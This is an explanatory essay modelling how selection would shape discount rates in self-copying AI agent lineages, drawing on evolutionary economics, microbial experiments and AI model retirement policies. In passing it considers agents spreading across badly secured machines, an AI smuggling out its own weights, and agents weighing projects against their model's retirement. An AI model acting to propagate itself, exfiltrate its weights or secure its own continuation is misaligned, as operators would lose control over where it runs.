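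Suppose instead that every machine had to deliver a fee of one unit of consumption goods each period, and the regulator scrapped the offspring of any that didn't. Machines could then multiply only until output per machine fell to 2, one unit for humans and one for a replacement. That happens with one machine, so the fee restores the highest possible consumption. A fee of half a unit would lead to 1.67 machines and consumption of 0.83. If the regulator measured deliveries with error and punished only obvious shortfalls, small mutations could again go unpunished.

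In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider taxing autonomous AI systems that absorb resources without producing anything for humans to consume. They compare the tax to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less capital to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the human discount rate, which they put at about 4 per cent. Human patience therefore determines how fast the AI systems' capital grows, as long as humans can collect the tax. If an AI lineage avoided a 4 per cent tax and reinvested the money, after a century it would be about 55 times as large as an otherwise identical lineage that paid.

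Rewards for service may also fade. Lo and Zhao find that rewarding helpful AI systems burdens the humans who do it but also benefits others. If everyone benefits equally, selection among humans eliminates those who take the trouble, and the AI systems lose their incentive to serve.

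## How do risks that strike all copies at once change the answer?

A million copies that each face a separate 5 per cent chance of deletion every period lose almost exactly 50,000 each time. If they all run in one data centre, the average loss may be the same but concentrated in fewer periods. For example, a failure might wipe out half the population in one period out of ten, with no losses in the other nine.

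Suppose each agent makes 0.10 new copies a period, so the population multiplies by 1.10 when nothing is deleted.

| | Separate faults | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nine periods in ten | × 1.045 | × 1.10 |
| One period in ten | × 1.045 | × 0.55 |
| Average of the ten | × 1.045 | × 1.045 |
| Long-run growth per period | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 copies after 100 periods, typically | 81,600 | 13,500 |

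The averages are equal, but growth compounds, so it takes more than seven good periods to make up for one halving. Long-run growth follows the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the outcomes and taking the root. Nine periods at 1.10 and one at 0.55 multiply to about 1.30, the same as ten periods at 1.026.

*Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) gives a starker example. If each person independently has an even chance of having two children or none, a large population stays about the same size. If a single coin toss decides for everyone in each generation, the expected population is still constant, but only because of a tiny chance that it becomes enormous. Eventually a toss leaves everyone childless and the population dies out.

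### Discounting through a crash

Shared failures slow growth, but Robson and Samuelson proved that they do not change the evolved discount rate if they strike all ages equally. A crash, like ordinary deletions, reduces the expected number of copies from acting now and from waiting by the same proportion. An agent therefore needs 1.10 later copies for each copy it gives up now, whatever share of the population survives, which is a discount rate of 9.5 per cent a period.

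When faults strike copies separately, the discount rate of 9.5 per cent equals growth (4.4) plus average mortality (5.1). The shared failure cuts growth to 2.6 per cent but leaves average mortality at 5.1, so the sum falls to 7.7 per cent while the discount rate stays at 9.5. Robson and Samuelson suggested this gap as one reason people discount more steeply than population growth and death rates would suggest.

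The apparent size of the gap depends on how one averages the deaths. Halving a population within one period takes a continuous deletion rate of 69 per cent during that period. Averaged over ten periods, that is 6.9 per cent, not 5.1, and adding growth of 2.6 per cent brings the total back to 9.5. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, discuss this point because the economists Robatto and Szentes had shown that shared risk makes no difference in a simple continuous-time model. Both results are correct, because shared risk slows growth relative to a steady population with the same average multiple, but not relative to one with the same average rate.

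For ageless agents, then, the discount rate still equals the growth rate plus the deletion rate if both are measured over the same period. Over a long record that includes disasters, growth is 2.6 per cent and deletion is 6.9 per cent, which add up to 9.5 per cent. Over a quiet period, the total is also 9.5 per cent, but all of it is growth. Combining growth from the long record with deletion from the quiet period would wrongly give 2.6 per cent.

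Prehistoric human populations had long-run growth close to zero, but hunter-gatherer groups today often grow by more than 2 per cent a year. Today's groups may simply be unlike our ancestors, but Robson and Samuelson also consider a "sawtooth" history, in which populations grew steadily for long periods and occasionally collapsed. At 2 per cent a year a population doubles in 35 years, so losing half its members every 35 years, or nine-tenths every 115 years, would keep it level in the long run. As long as a collapse doesn't change the mix of ages, it favours no variant over another, and discounting follows the growth rate of the good years. Adding 2 per cent to hunter-gatherer death rates gives a discount rate of 3 to 6 per cent a year, which closes only a small part of the gap with the rates implied by people's actual choices.

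Software populations at the compute limit could also follow a sawtooth of crashes and regrowth. Letting running copies keep their machines favours patience, but a few crashes can undo that advantage. In the earlier example, the discount rate was only 0.001 a day when the population was full and running copies kept their machines. Suppose a failure deletes half the copies but leaves the machines intact. Survivors that copy themselves at 0.10 a day fill the gap in a week, and each becomes two copies. In the same week, each survivor of a rare variant that copies at half that rate becomes only 1.4 copies on average, so the variant loses 29 per cent of its share of the population. After ten such failures, it has about a thirty-second of its original share.

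### Rewards that outlast the disaster

In Robson and Samuelson's calculation, the crash threatens the waiting agent as much as it threatens the copy made today, but some rewards are safer than the agents who wait for them. Suppose a lineage of a million copies can give up 100 of them now for 100 next period, guaranteed even if there is a crash. In a good period the lineage grows by a tenth, so each guaranteed copy adds 91 per cent as much to it, proportionally, as a copy does today. In a crash the lineage shrinks to 55 per cent of its size, so each guaranteed copy adds 182 per cent as much. Weighted by the chances of a good period and a crash, these figures average exactly 100 per cent, so a guaranteed copy next period is worth as much to the lineage as a copy today.

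The lineage should therefore be indifferent, so its discount rate on such rewards is zero even though the lineage is growing by 2.6 per cent a period. With separate faults, the discount rate would be 4.4 per cent. Shared risk makes the lineage more patient about rewards that can survive the disaster, because they arrive when copies are scarce, but it does not make the agent more patient about opportunities that disappear with it.

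### Training and age

Robatto and Szentes's neutral result holds for agents that can copy themselves from their first day, but a delay before copying restores the penalty. Suppose no agents are deleted and the copying rate alternates between long spells at zero and equally long spells at 0.20 a day. A population of agents that need no training grows as fast as it would at a constant rate of 0.10 a day. If each agent must train for ten days before it can copy itself, the equation in Robson and Samuelson's 2019 paper gives growth of 4.3 per cent a day, compared with 5.7 per cent at a constant 0.10. Growth is slower with the alternating rate because doubling the copying rate does not double growth when each new generation still has to wait ten days.

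Risks that affect only one age can raise or lower growth, depending on the age. In the same paper, Robson and Samuelson find that small, rare swings in the fertility of young creatures speed up growth, while swings in the fertility of old ones slow it down. When the young reproduce more, the population grows faster and becomes younger, so more of its members are at the age with higher fertility. Higher fertility among the old also speeds up growth, but this makes the old a smaller share of the population. For ageless agents that copy themselves at 0.10 a day, the dividing line between young and old would be ten days, the average age in the population.

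Discounting can also change with age. In Robson and Samuelson's original model, shared shocks hit some ages harder than others, but no age is riskier than the rest on average. Selection then favours discount rates slightly below 9.5 per cent in an example like the one above, and the rates fall as the creature ages. A variant that reproduces only when young depends entirely on newborns surviving, whereas later births spread that risk over more age groups. The creature looks impatient when young but never reverses a plan, because its preferences depend on its age and not on how close the reward is.

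These results need not apply to software whose risks don't depend on how long it has been running. They might apply if operators occasionally removed all agents that had been running for more than a month. Even then, it is uncertain whether discount rates would rise or fall with age. Robson and Samuelson also construct a case in which they rise, where newborn survival depends on the parent's age.

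### When nobody survives

A crash that destroys every copy is different from one that leaves survivors. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate the yearly risk that an individual dies, m, from the yearly risk that the whole species goes extinct, M. A selfish individual has no reason to distinguish the two risks, but someone who cares about a whole dynasty does, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

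Growiec and Prettner count the wellbeing of every member of the dynasty, so population growth lowers their discount rate by adding people who will benefit, whereas in Fisher's loan growth raises the rate. The two effects vanish when the population is constant. In that case, a genetic lineage in their model values a benefit one year from now at

(1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α)

times the same benefit today. The number α describes how much of the genome survives reproduction. Growiec and Prettner keep it below one, because sex and mutation lose some of the genome, and exact copying is the limit in which it reaches one. The table shows how much value a benefit loses with each year of delay if m is 4 per cent.

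| | Extinction risk 0.1% a year | Extinction risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Lineage with α = ½ | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Lineage of exact copies | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Exact copies discount the future only for extinction risk, not for individual deaths, so a tenfold rise in extinction risk makes them discount ten times as steeply. A benefit a century away falls from 90 per cent of what it would be worth today to 37 per cent. The greater the danger, the less a dynasty gains from long-term investments, including investments in its own safety, which is the paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title. They allow an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the danger, since those would also lower the discount rate.

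Selection wouldn't produce this discount rate. The dynasty in their model values whatever its members enjoy before extinction, but none of that leaves descendants if the population dies out. Under Growiec and Prettner's formula, an agent in a stable population with a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction should turn down 100.5 copies next year in place of 100 now. A variant that accepts the trade will have more copies than one that refuses in every future with survivors, and if everyone dies, neither will have any. Collins makes the same point about the shared coin toss, where discounting matters only if the population survives. An agent reasoning about its own prospects may have good reason to discount for extinction, but after long competition most agents would be ones that didn't.

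### Copies that fail together

Copies of an AI model share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A flaw in one copy is therefore a flaw in all of them. The copies may also share an owner and a government.

In June 2026 a single US government order stopped every publicly available copy of two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's other models kept running. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access would begin to return on 1 July, after 19 days.

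Planned retirements also affect all copies of a model at once. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), OpenAI chose one day to shut off seventeen model versions, including fine-tuned ones, which have had extra training for a particular use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists six retired models, which lasted between 12 and 25 months from the dates in their names. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs capacity to run new ones, so these are evictions at the compute limit, but they remove every copy of a variant at once instead of random copies.

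Retirement differs from a crash because it comes with a warning. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and for each current model it names a date, usually a year after release, before which it does not expect to retire the model. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a known end date does not change how an individual discounts benefits that arrive before it, but benefits after it are worth nothing. An agent running on a model with nine months left could be perfectly patient about a project that takes eight months and have no interest in one that takes ten. The ten-month project keeps its value only if the replacement model inherits it and counts as the same lineage.

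### What backups and dispersal can save

A deleted model can be run again if its weights are stored, so many deletions are only pauses. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also hopes to make retired models available again, and has already done so with one of them. Claude Opus 3 formally retired on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still reach it, as the company explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic doesn't promise the same for other models because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number.

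A variant that pauses still loses some of its share of the population, because its rivals keep multiplying. If they grow by 10 per cent a period, a variant that stops for seven periods comes back with about half its former share. A backup can also be lost if whoever keeps it fails. Anthropic's promise to keep backups lasts for the lifetime of the company, so if the company failed, both the running copies and the stored ones could be lost.

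Backups also preserve the flaw that led to the shutdown. If a model turns out to be dangerous, its owner may not want to keep a backup. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous AI could be unacceptably reckless, since outsiders might steal them or the AI might smuggle them out. Variants that are shut down for being dangerous may therefore be the least likely to have a backup.

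Spreading copies over several sites works better against local failures. In the example with a shared failure, growth was 2.6 per cent a period with every copy in one place. If the lineage splits equally between two sites that fail independently, and evens out the numbers after each period, growth rises to 3.7 per cent. With ten sites it reaches 4.3 per cent, almost as high as when each copy fails independently. If the numbers are never evened out, each site grows at only 2.6 per cent.

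Copies of a model are already somewhat dispersed because different operators run them. Anthropic notes that Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models on Bedrock, as Google does for the version it manages, so a model can remain available there after Anthropic retires it from its own platform. But exact copies share any flaw in the weights, so protection against such flaws requires variants that differ from one another.

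### Seeds that stay in the ground

Many desert plants that live for only one season face a shared risk, because a bad year can kill every seed that sprouts. They leave some of their seeds dormant each year, even when it rains. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and a seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed always survives. If every seed sprouts, the plant's line quadruples in good years but dies out in the first bad one. If one-third sprout, the line doubles in good years and shrinks by a third in bad ones, for long-run growth of about 15 per cent a year.

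Biologists call this bet-hedging. The plant accepts fewer offspring on average in return for less variation. A plant that sprouts all its seeds multiplies by an average of 2 a year and the cautious plant by only 1.33, but the cautious plant's line survives. A Stanford article on evolution and economic decisions makes the same point about households, whose fitness multiplies from one generation to the next, so boom years can't make up for a single generation without offspring.

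Stored software copies, like dormant seeds that never rot, neither multiply nor die, so their return is zero. In the example where one period in ten halves the population, the lineage's discount rate on disaster-proof copies was also zero, so putting the first few copies into storage would just break even. If the failure destroyed 60 per cent of running copies instead of 50, storage would be worthwhile. A lineage that ran all its copies would grow by 0.4 per cent a period in the long run, while one that kept 39 per cent of them in storage would grow by 1.1 per cent. But in good periods the lineage with stored copies would grow by only 6 per cent while its rivals grew by 10, so an observer might mistake it for a losing variant.

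Unlike a seed, which sprouts when it rains, a stored copy runs only if someone starts it. Under Anthropic's policy the company makes that decision, so storage preserves the variant, but the variant can't restart itself.

### Attitudes to shared gambles

Lineages can also choose how much shared risk to take. In 1997 Hanson suggested that selection in a large population leaves creatures with very little aversion to independent risks and a strong aversion to shared ones. This might explain why people worry less about heart attacks and car accidents than about war, ecological collapse or a plague. In a later blog post, *Evolved Desires*, he adds that a lineage should not care which of its members win a contest among themselves.

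Hanson argues that selection favours roughly logarithmic attitudes to shocks that a whole lineage shares, so that every doubling is worth the same. A lineage of 100 copies would be indifferent between staying at 100 and taking an even chance of 200 or 50, although the gamble averages 125. It would refuse any gamble that carried a chance of extinction, whatever the prize. This corresponds to an a of 1 in the Ramsey rule, the value at which a lineage with no pure time preference saves as much as selection favours.

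Carl Shulman disagreed, expecting competition to favour entities that value a share of the reachable universe in direct proportion to its size. Such an entity would value a 1 per cent chance of taking everything as much as an equal split among 100 lineages. Hanson replied that success in the distant future is the product of very many separate steps, and that an agent with almost any attitude to the final result would value the outcome of each step logarithmically.

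A commenter showed that this goes too far. Suppose that in each of 3,000 periods a cautious creature has 100 offspring, while a risky one has an even chance of having 1 or 1,000, and all risky creatures get the same result in a given period. An agent that values final numbers in direct proportion should always take the risk, because it gives about 500 offspring per period on average. But the risky type ends up ahead only if it gets the higher number in more than 2,000 of the 3,000 periods, which is so unlikely that the cautious type almost certainly takes over. Hanson is right about which behaviour selection favours, but an agent that reasoned from an explicit goal about the far future could still side with Shulman.

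The commenter also doubted that such risks are common, since a growing lineage spreads into new places and its members stop sharing the same luck. This objection is good for animals but weaker for software, because ten million identical copies can occupy every data centre in the world and still share one set of flaws. The copies are also likely to make the same choice given the same facts. If they all bet on the same event, millions of gambles that could have been independent become one. In the commenter's example, the risky option is about five times as good as the cautious one when each copy tosses its own coin, but about a third as good when they all depend on the same toss.

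## When does selection favour taking now over waiting?

In the saving models, patient lineages came to own nearly everything because they kept whatever they saved. If rivals can take an agent's savings, waiting may be a mistake even for an agent with no time preference.

### When others can take the savings

Suppose savings grow by a factor G each period, and rivals seize them with probability q before the owner can use them. A unit left in store becomes G(1 − q) units on average, so saving it beats using it now only if

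G(1 − q) > 1

Savings that double each period are worth leaving to grow only if the chance of losing them each period is below one half. If they grow by 10 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of loss is already too high. When growth and loss are continuous, the savings must grow at a faster rate than others seize them. The condition is stricter if the agent has another way to grow. If it could buy running copies of itself that nobody can take and that multiply by 1.5 each period, it should prefer the doubling savings only if the chance of losing them is below a quarter.

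In the standard model, the risk of deletion cancels out because copies made today are as likely to be deleted as agents that wait. The risk of theft doesn't cancel out. It favours taking now, because thieves can take resources that an agent has stored but not those it has already used.

Even savings that pass the test can be too risky for a small lineage. If savings double each period unless they are lost, and the chance of loss is 40 per cent, they grow by an average of 20 per cent per period. But a single store has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, so the lineage needs many stores that thieves can't empty all at once.

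Selection is even less likely to favour saving when lineages draw on the same pool. Suppose ten lineages take equal shares of a pool, and whatever they leave in it doubles over one period. A lineage that leaves one unit gets back a tenth of two units, or 0.2, while the other nine get 1.8 between them. The lineage gains by leaving the unit only if the pool grows more than tenfold.

Even a perfectly patient agent would take what it could now in these cases, so taking now isn't evidence of pure time preference. But conflict can also favour agents that really do care less about the future.

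### Farmers and Sheriffs

*Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between Farmers, who grow wheat, and Sheriffs, who live partly off Farmers. Everyone starts each round with one bushel, and players meet at random. Farmers decide how much wheat to plant and harvest it one period later. A Sheriff who meets a Farmer can spend wheat on the means to punish and then demand a share of the harvest. If the Farmer refuses, the Sheriff punishes them one period after the harvest. The Farmer also gets a fixed bonus from the meeting, which represents services such as protection.

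In this game, a bushel adds equally to fitness whenever it arrives, but Farmers may discount later bushels. Punishment comes one period after payment is due, so a Farmer will pay at most the threatened damage times the Farmer's discount factor. The Sheriff can see how patient the Farmer is and chooses the threat and the demand accordingly.

In the following example, planting k bushels yields a harvest of √(2k), and spending k bushels on punishment lets a Sheriff destroy 2√k.

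| Bushels | Fully patient Farmer | Farmer with a discount factor of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Harvested | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gain from farming | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Spent by the Sheriff on punishment | 1 | 0.25 |
| Damage threatened | 2 | 1 |
| Sheriff's demand | 2 | 0.5 |

An impatient Farmer loses an eighth of a bushel every round by planting too little, but saves one and a half bushels each time it meets a Sheriff. Impatient Farmers therefore do better than patient ones if more than one player in twelve is a Sheriff.

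When Farmers can have any degree of patience, Levine and colleagues find that the population settles at a stable mix of Farmers and Sheriffs if the bonus is large enough. With a bonus of two bushels, their equations give about 8 per cent Sheriffs, and Farmers with a discount factor of about 0.76. Sheriffs become completely patient, because they spend first and collect later. The population as a whole would do best with patient Farmers, who would produce more, and Sheriffs with no interest in the future, who wouldn't waste wheat on threats.

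This is selection for pure time preference, because the Farmers face no uncertainty and a later bushel adds as much to their fitness as an earlier one. It happens only if Sheriffs can tell patient Farmers from impatient ones. Otherwise Sheriffs would demand the same from both, and impatient Farmers would produce less.

Software may meet this condition better than people do. Levine and colleagues suggest that Sheriffs could judge a Farmer by how its parents behaved, although mutations would make this less reliable. If agents are exact copies, one agent's record is a good guide to how all the others will behave.

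The rest of the game fits software less well. Impatience protects Farmers only because the punishment comes late and the Sheriff needs them to agree to pay, so it would not help an agent whose rival could take over its machine. A patient agent might also have a better defence if it could prove that it would never give in to a threat, perhaps by letting others inspect its instructions. A Sheriff would then have no reason to threaten it, and it would keep the full half bushel it earns from farming. The game leaves out such agents because its Farmers differ only in their discount factors. Where agents can make such commitments, selection should favour patient agents that refuse to pay over impatient ones.

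### The race at the frontier

Selection also favours taking now when resources go to whoever arrives first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models replicators that spread through space by sending out "seeds". A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star, grows a colony, and launches more seeds, most of which fail on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it. After many generations, the only colonists left at the front are those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

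Suppose one seed in 1,000 survives a flight of ten light-years, which takes 20 years. A hasty colony strips the richest material from its oasis and launches 1,000 seeds after ten years. On average one survives, so the line advances ten light-years every 30 years. A thrifty colony develops its oasis for 100 years and launches a million seeds. One seed in a million survives a flight of 20 light-years, so this line advances 20 light-years every 140 years. After 21,000 years, the hasty line is 7,000 light-years out and the thrifty one 3,000. By the time the thrifty line reaches a new region, hasty colonies have long since taken the best oases there.

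Hanson's frontier colonists care little about what happens to an oasis once their seeds have left. But they have what Hanson calls "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the front. They value a seed at the front in a million years as much as one there today, and discount only returns that fall behind. Similarly, the em lineages discounted copies steeply but didn't discount shares of the economy at all.

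Behind the front, seeds often find the oases already taken, so each generation stays longer before launching, and being slightly closer to the front matters less. In the 1998 model, these colonists still try to catch up, and they abandon resources that grow too slowly to be worth the delay. A mailing-list member objected that squatters would soon follow the pioneers. Hanson thought this plausible but had not modelled it.

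Hanson (2008) argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that if even a few colonists stay put, these squatters can soon fill the region behind the front, and that a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources to defend than to conquer. Selection should favour saving again once ownership is this secure. Hanson expects the squatters' habits to be somewhat arbitrary, because selection at the front hardly affects them. He doesn't work out what later competition among the squatters would favour.

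Enforced property rights could slow the race. But in Hanson's model, catching colonists who get ahead becomes roughly exponentially harder as their lead grows, so he thinks coordination would have to begin before the colonists scatter. He sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

The argument also depends on colonisation happening in many short hops, because selection acts with each new generation. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that long-range colonisation takes few generations and might lead to different strategies.

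Software could go through many generations quickly, but on Earth most hardware has an owner before any agent arrives. The owner can decide which agents run on a new data centre, so arriving first gives an agent no claim to it. The frontier model fits unguarded machines better. If agents could spread across badly secured computers on the internet, selection would favour those that spread fastest, even if they wasted most of what they found.

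### Bacteria in a flask and in droplets

Microbes are the nearest living equivalent of easily copied agents. Many can burn sugar quickly and get little energy from it, or burn it slowly and get more. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) compared these strategies using simulations and biochemical evidence in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*. They concluded that fast, wasteful cells can win when all cells share the same food, but slow, efficient ones may evolve where space keeps competitors apart.

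For example, suppose a fast type doubles every hour and a thrifty type every hour and a half, but the thrifty type makes 60 cells from the amount of sugar the fast type uses to make 40. If equal numbers share a flask and the sugar lasts six hours, the fast cells multiply by 64 and the thrifty ones by 16, so the thrifty type's share falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If each cell instead has its own droplet of sugar and enough time to finish it, the thrifty type's share rises to 60 per cent. After ten such rounds, it is 98 per cent.

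Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, enclosed single cells of the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* in tiny drops of growth medium surrounded by oil, and repeated this over many rounds. Mutants that got more total growth out of their sugar spread, even though they grew more slowly than their ancestors. They had changed how they took up glucose and had switched to a more efficient kind of fermentation.

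Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016) explain in *Public goods and metabolic strategies* why the droplets have to be small. Each generally ends up with no more than 100 cells, so a fast mutant is unlikely to arise inside a droplet and take the sugar from its neighbours. With millions of droplets, efficient mutants still have plenty of chances to appear. Speed matters only if the experimenters mix the droplets for the next round before the cells finish their sugar. Otherwise, a cell that makes its copies late in a round loses nothing, so the discount rate within the round is effectively zero.

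In *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* (2023), McCully, Yao and colleagues tested the same idea on existing strains. Their fast-growing strain of *L. lactis* got two units of cellular energy from each glucose molecule, and their slower one got three. Growing the bacteria in separate droplets favoured the slower strain. When the team grew bacteria from human stool in droplets, a gut species that is hard to isolate rose from 0.8 to 17.8 per cent of the community.

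Selection for higher yield may not require walls. In *Biofilm cultivation facilitates coexistence and adaptive evolution in an industrial bacterial community*, *L. lactis* evolved for about 100 generations on small beads, where cells can grow in a film and stay near their relatives. Cells that had shared the beads with another species reached higher yields, but the other species may have caused this as much as the film did.

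But private food doesn't always make bacteria less wasteful. Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, put *E. coli* through 53 rounds of growth in droplets. They expected it to stop releasing part of its glucose as acetate, which biologists usually regard as a wasteful consequence of growing fast. It didn't stop, even after another 25 rounds. The strain they studied most closely grew 39 per cent faster on glucose than its ancestor and produced 23 per cent more cells, which were 11 per cent smaller. Some of the improvement came from a mutation that repaired a known defect in the laboratory strain.

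Rabbers and colleagues point out that *E. coli* can eat the acetate it excretes after the glucose runs out, whereas *L. lactis* can't eat its own waste. In a private droplet no rival can take the acetate first, so the cells that produced it can eat it later. The result also shows that droplets select for a higher number of cells, however the cells achieve it. If each software lineage had a fixed amount of compute, selection might likewise produce smaller agents instead of more patient ones.

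### Dying early for distant descendants

Restraint can evolve even when resources are neither owned nor walled off, if competitors spread only to neighbouring places. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015) simulated this on a grid in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*. Each square is empty, holds a resource such as grass, or holds a consumer that lives on the grass. Grass spreads to neighbouring empty squares, and consumers spread to neighbouring squares with grass. At each step, a consumer may use up its grass and starve, which leaves the square empty, or die from a built-in cause, which leaves the grass for others. Offspring inherit their parent's rates of reproduction and built-in death, with occasional mutations.

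Built-in death evolved and persisted, even though one might expect selection to eliminate it. In a typical setting, consumers had a 5 per cent chance of exhausting their square at each step, and the chance of built-in death settled at about 18 per cent. Longer-lived mutants often had more descendants at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations, but those descendants ended up surrounded by bare ground.

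In the same setting, a single consumer whose descendants could evolve built-in death took over an immortal population in about 2.5 per cent of attempts, roughly a thousand times the success rate of an ordinary immortal newcomer. Across all settings, immortal consumers never took over a mortal population in several million attempts. The immortal populations evolved their own form of restraint, slow reproduction, while the mortal ones usually reproduced as fast as the model allowed and died young.

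The advantage of built-in death depends on offspring settling near their parents and on resources that consumers can exhaust. When offspring could land far away relative to the size of the grid, lineages mixed, restraint disappeared, and the consumers ate everything and died out. When grass was plentiful, selection no longer limited lifespans. Werfel and colleagues think these conditions are common in nature, but most biologists who study ageing hold that selection can't favour a shorter life unless the individual gets something in return.

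Software agents usually meet neither condition, because they can copy themselves to another continent in seconds and running a copy doesn't use up the machine. The model might apply to copies that stay close together and share something they can exhaust, such as a local energy reserve. Even then, a short life would not be a sign of impatience, because lineages with built-in death do better in the long run.

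### Ownership, queues and free access

An operator's rules for sharing compute can determine whether hasty or thrifty agents spread. Suppose two lineages, Hasty and Thrifty, compete for 1,200 hours of computer time a month. Hasty needs 30 hours to make a copy and Thrifty needs 20, but Hasty makes copies twice as fast when computer time isn't limited. It therefore uses computer time three times as fast.

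| How the operator shares the hours | Hasty's new copies | Thrifty's new copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each lineage owns 600 hours | 20 | 30 |
| Queue: lineages take turns, with equal hours per turn | 20 | 30 |
| Queue: lineages take turns, with one copy per turn | 24 | 24 |
| Queue: one copy per request, with no limit on requests | 30 | 15 |
| Free access | 30 | 15 |

Under free access, Hasty uses 900 of the 1,200 hours before they run out. Ownership has the same effect as the droplets, because Thrifty can use hours slowly without losing any to Hasty.

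A queue can favour either lineage, depending on its rules. If each lineage gets equal hours in turn, the result is the same as under ownership. If each turn lasts long enough to make one copy, however many hours that takes, Thrifty gains nothing by being efficient. If lineages can make unlimited requests, Hasty fills the queue with its own requests and does as well as under free access. In any queue, as with eviction, an agent can safely wait for a better opportunity only if it keeps its place.

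An agent benefits from waiting only while it still owns what it saves. If unused hours expire at the end of the month, no agent has a reason to save them for the next one. Similarly, bacteria lose any sugar they haven't finished to others when the droplets merge. Agents would then be patient within the month and use any remaining hours on its last day.

Ownership also has to be secure. Thrifty makes one and a half times as many copies as Hasty from the same number of hours, so by the seizure condition it can lose up to a third of its hours and still keep up. But if Hasty takes those hours for itself, Thrifty loses its advantage after losing only a fifth, because Thrifty then has 480 hours, Hasty has 720, and each makes 24 copies.

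## Would selection act on AI agents at all, and on which unit?

The models so far assume that selection is at work. For selection to act on time preference, agents must differ in patience, copies must inherit the patience of the agent they were copied from, and patience must affect how many copies an agent leaves. Software can meet the inheritance condition better than any animal, but it may not meet the other two.

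### Exact copies and new variants

Exact copying preserves a trait but creates no new variants. Suppose the best discount rate is 2 per cent a year, and a population starts with agents that discount at 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Selection can favour the 5 per cent type but cannot bring the rate below 5 per cent.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives this limit from a theorem by Fisher. Without mutation, average fitness (here the number of copies an agent leaves) rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half the agents leave two copies and half leave four, the average is 3 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 3⅓. As the average approaches 4, the variance shrinks to zero and selection can raise fitness no further. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar case with two AI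 lineages whose behaviour never changes, so the population adapts only as their shares shift.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that many AI models are single systems that can't generate heritable variation by themselves. New variants have to come from outside the model, for example from a developer who retrains it or a user who rewrites its instructions. In the simulations of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), users choose a model and an attitude for their assistants, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. Random changes, with a probability of 0.25 per cent for each choice, introduce new combinations.

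AI systems could also design their own successors, which might have little in common with their parents. Harris finds that fitness need not rise in that case. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. For example, suppose one program's line doubles every generation. Another puts its effort into designing a better successor, so it only replaces itself in the first generation, but its line then triples every generation. After three generations, the first line has eight members and the second has nine. Selection would favor this investment even if neither program had any attitude to the future.

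For selection to act on patience directly, patience must also affect how often an agent is copied. If customers choose a model because it writes good code, its attitude towards its own future copies doesn't affect how many copies are made. Patience could still change as a side effect of selection for something else. In one of the simulated markets that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, accuracy collapsed because the market favoured agents that used fewer tokens, and those agents made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. If patient agents also tended to use more tokens, the same market would eliminate them.

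### How fast shares shift

Even when all the conditions hold, selection corrects small errors in a discount rate very slowly. In the earlier example, agents train before they copy themselves. If none are deleted, the best variant trains for 11.7 days, discounts at 8.6 per cent a day and doubles in number about every eight days. The table compares it with variants that discount more steeply and so start copying sooner.

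| Rival's discount rate per day | Rival's training time | Best variant's gain on the rival per doubling | Best variant's share after 30 doublings, starting from 1% | Doublings it needs to go from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9% | 9.2 days | 1% | 1.3% | 462 |
| 17.9% | 5.6 days | 10% | 15% | 48 |
| 52.5% | 1.9 days | 50% | 99.9% | 11 |

Thirty doublings turn one agent into a billion. If the best variant has an advantage of 1 per cent per doubling, its share has hardly increased by then. To reach half the population, it would have to multiply by a factor of about 10¹³⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A population boom can therefore eliminate extremely impatient variants, but it will end long before it eliminates those whose discount rates are a quarter too high.

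Selection can continue in a full population, because new copies keep replacing old ones. Under random eviction, the best variant would go from 1 per cent to half the population in about ten years. Selection would therefore eventually lead to the exact discount rates in the models, but real populations could differ noticeably from those rates for a long time.

### The copy, the lineage and the firm

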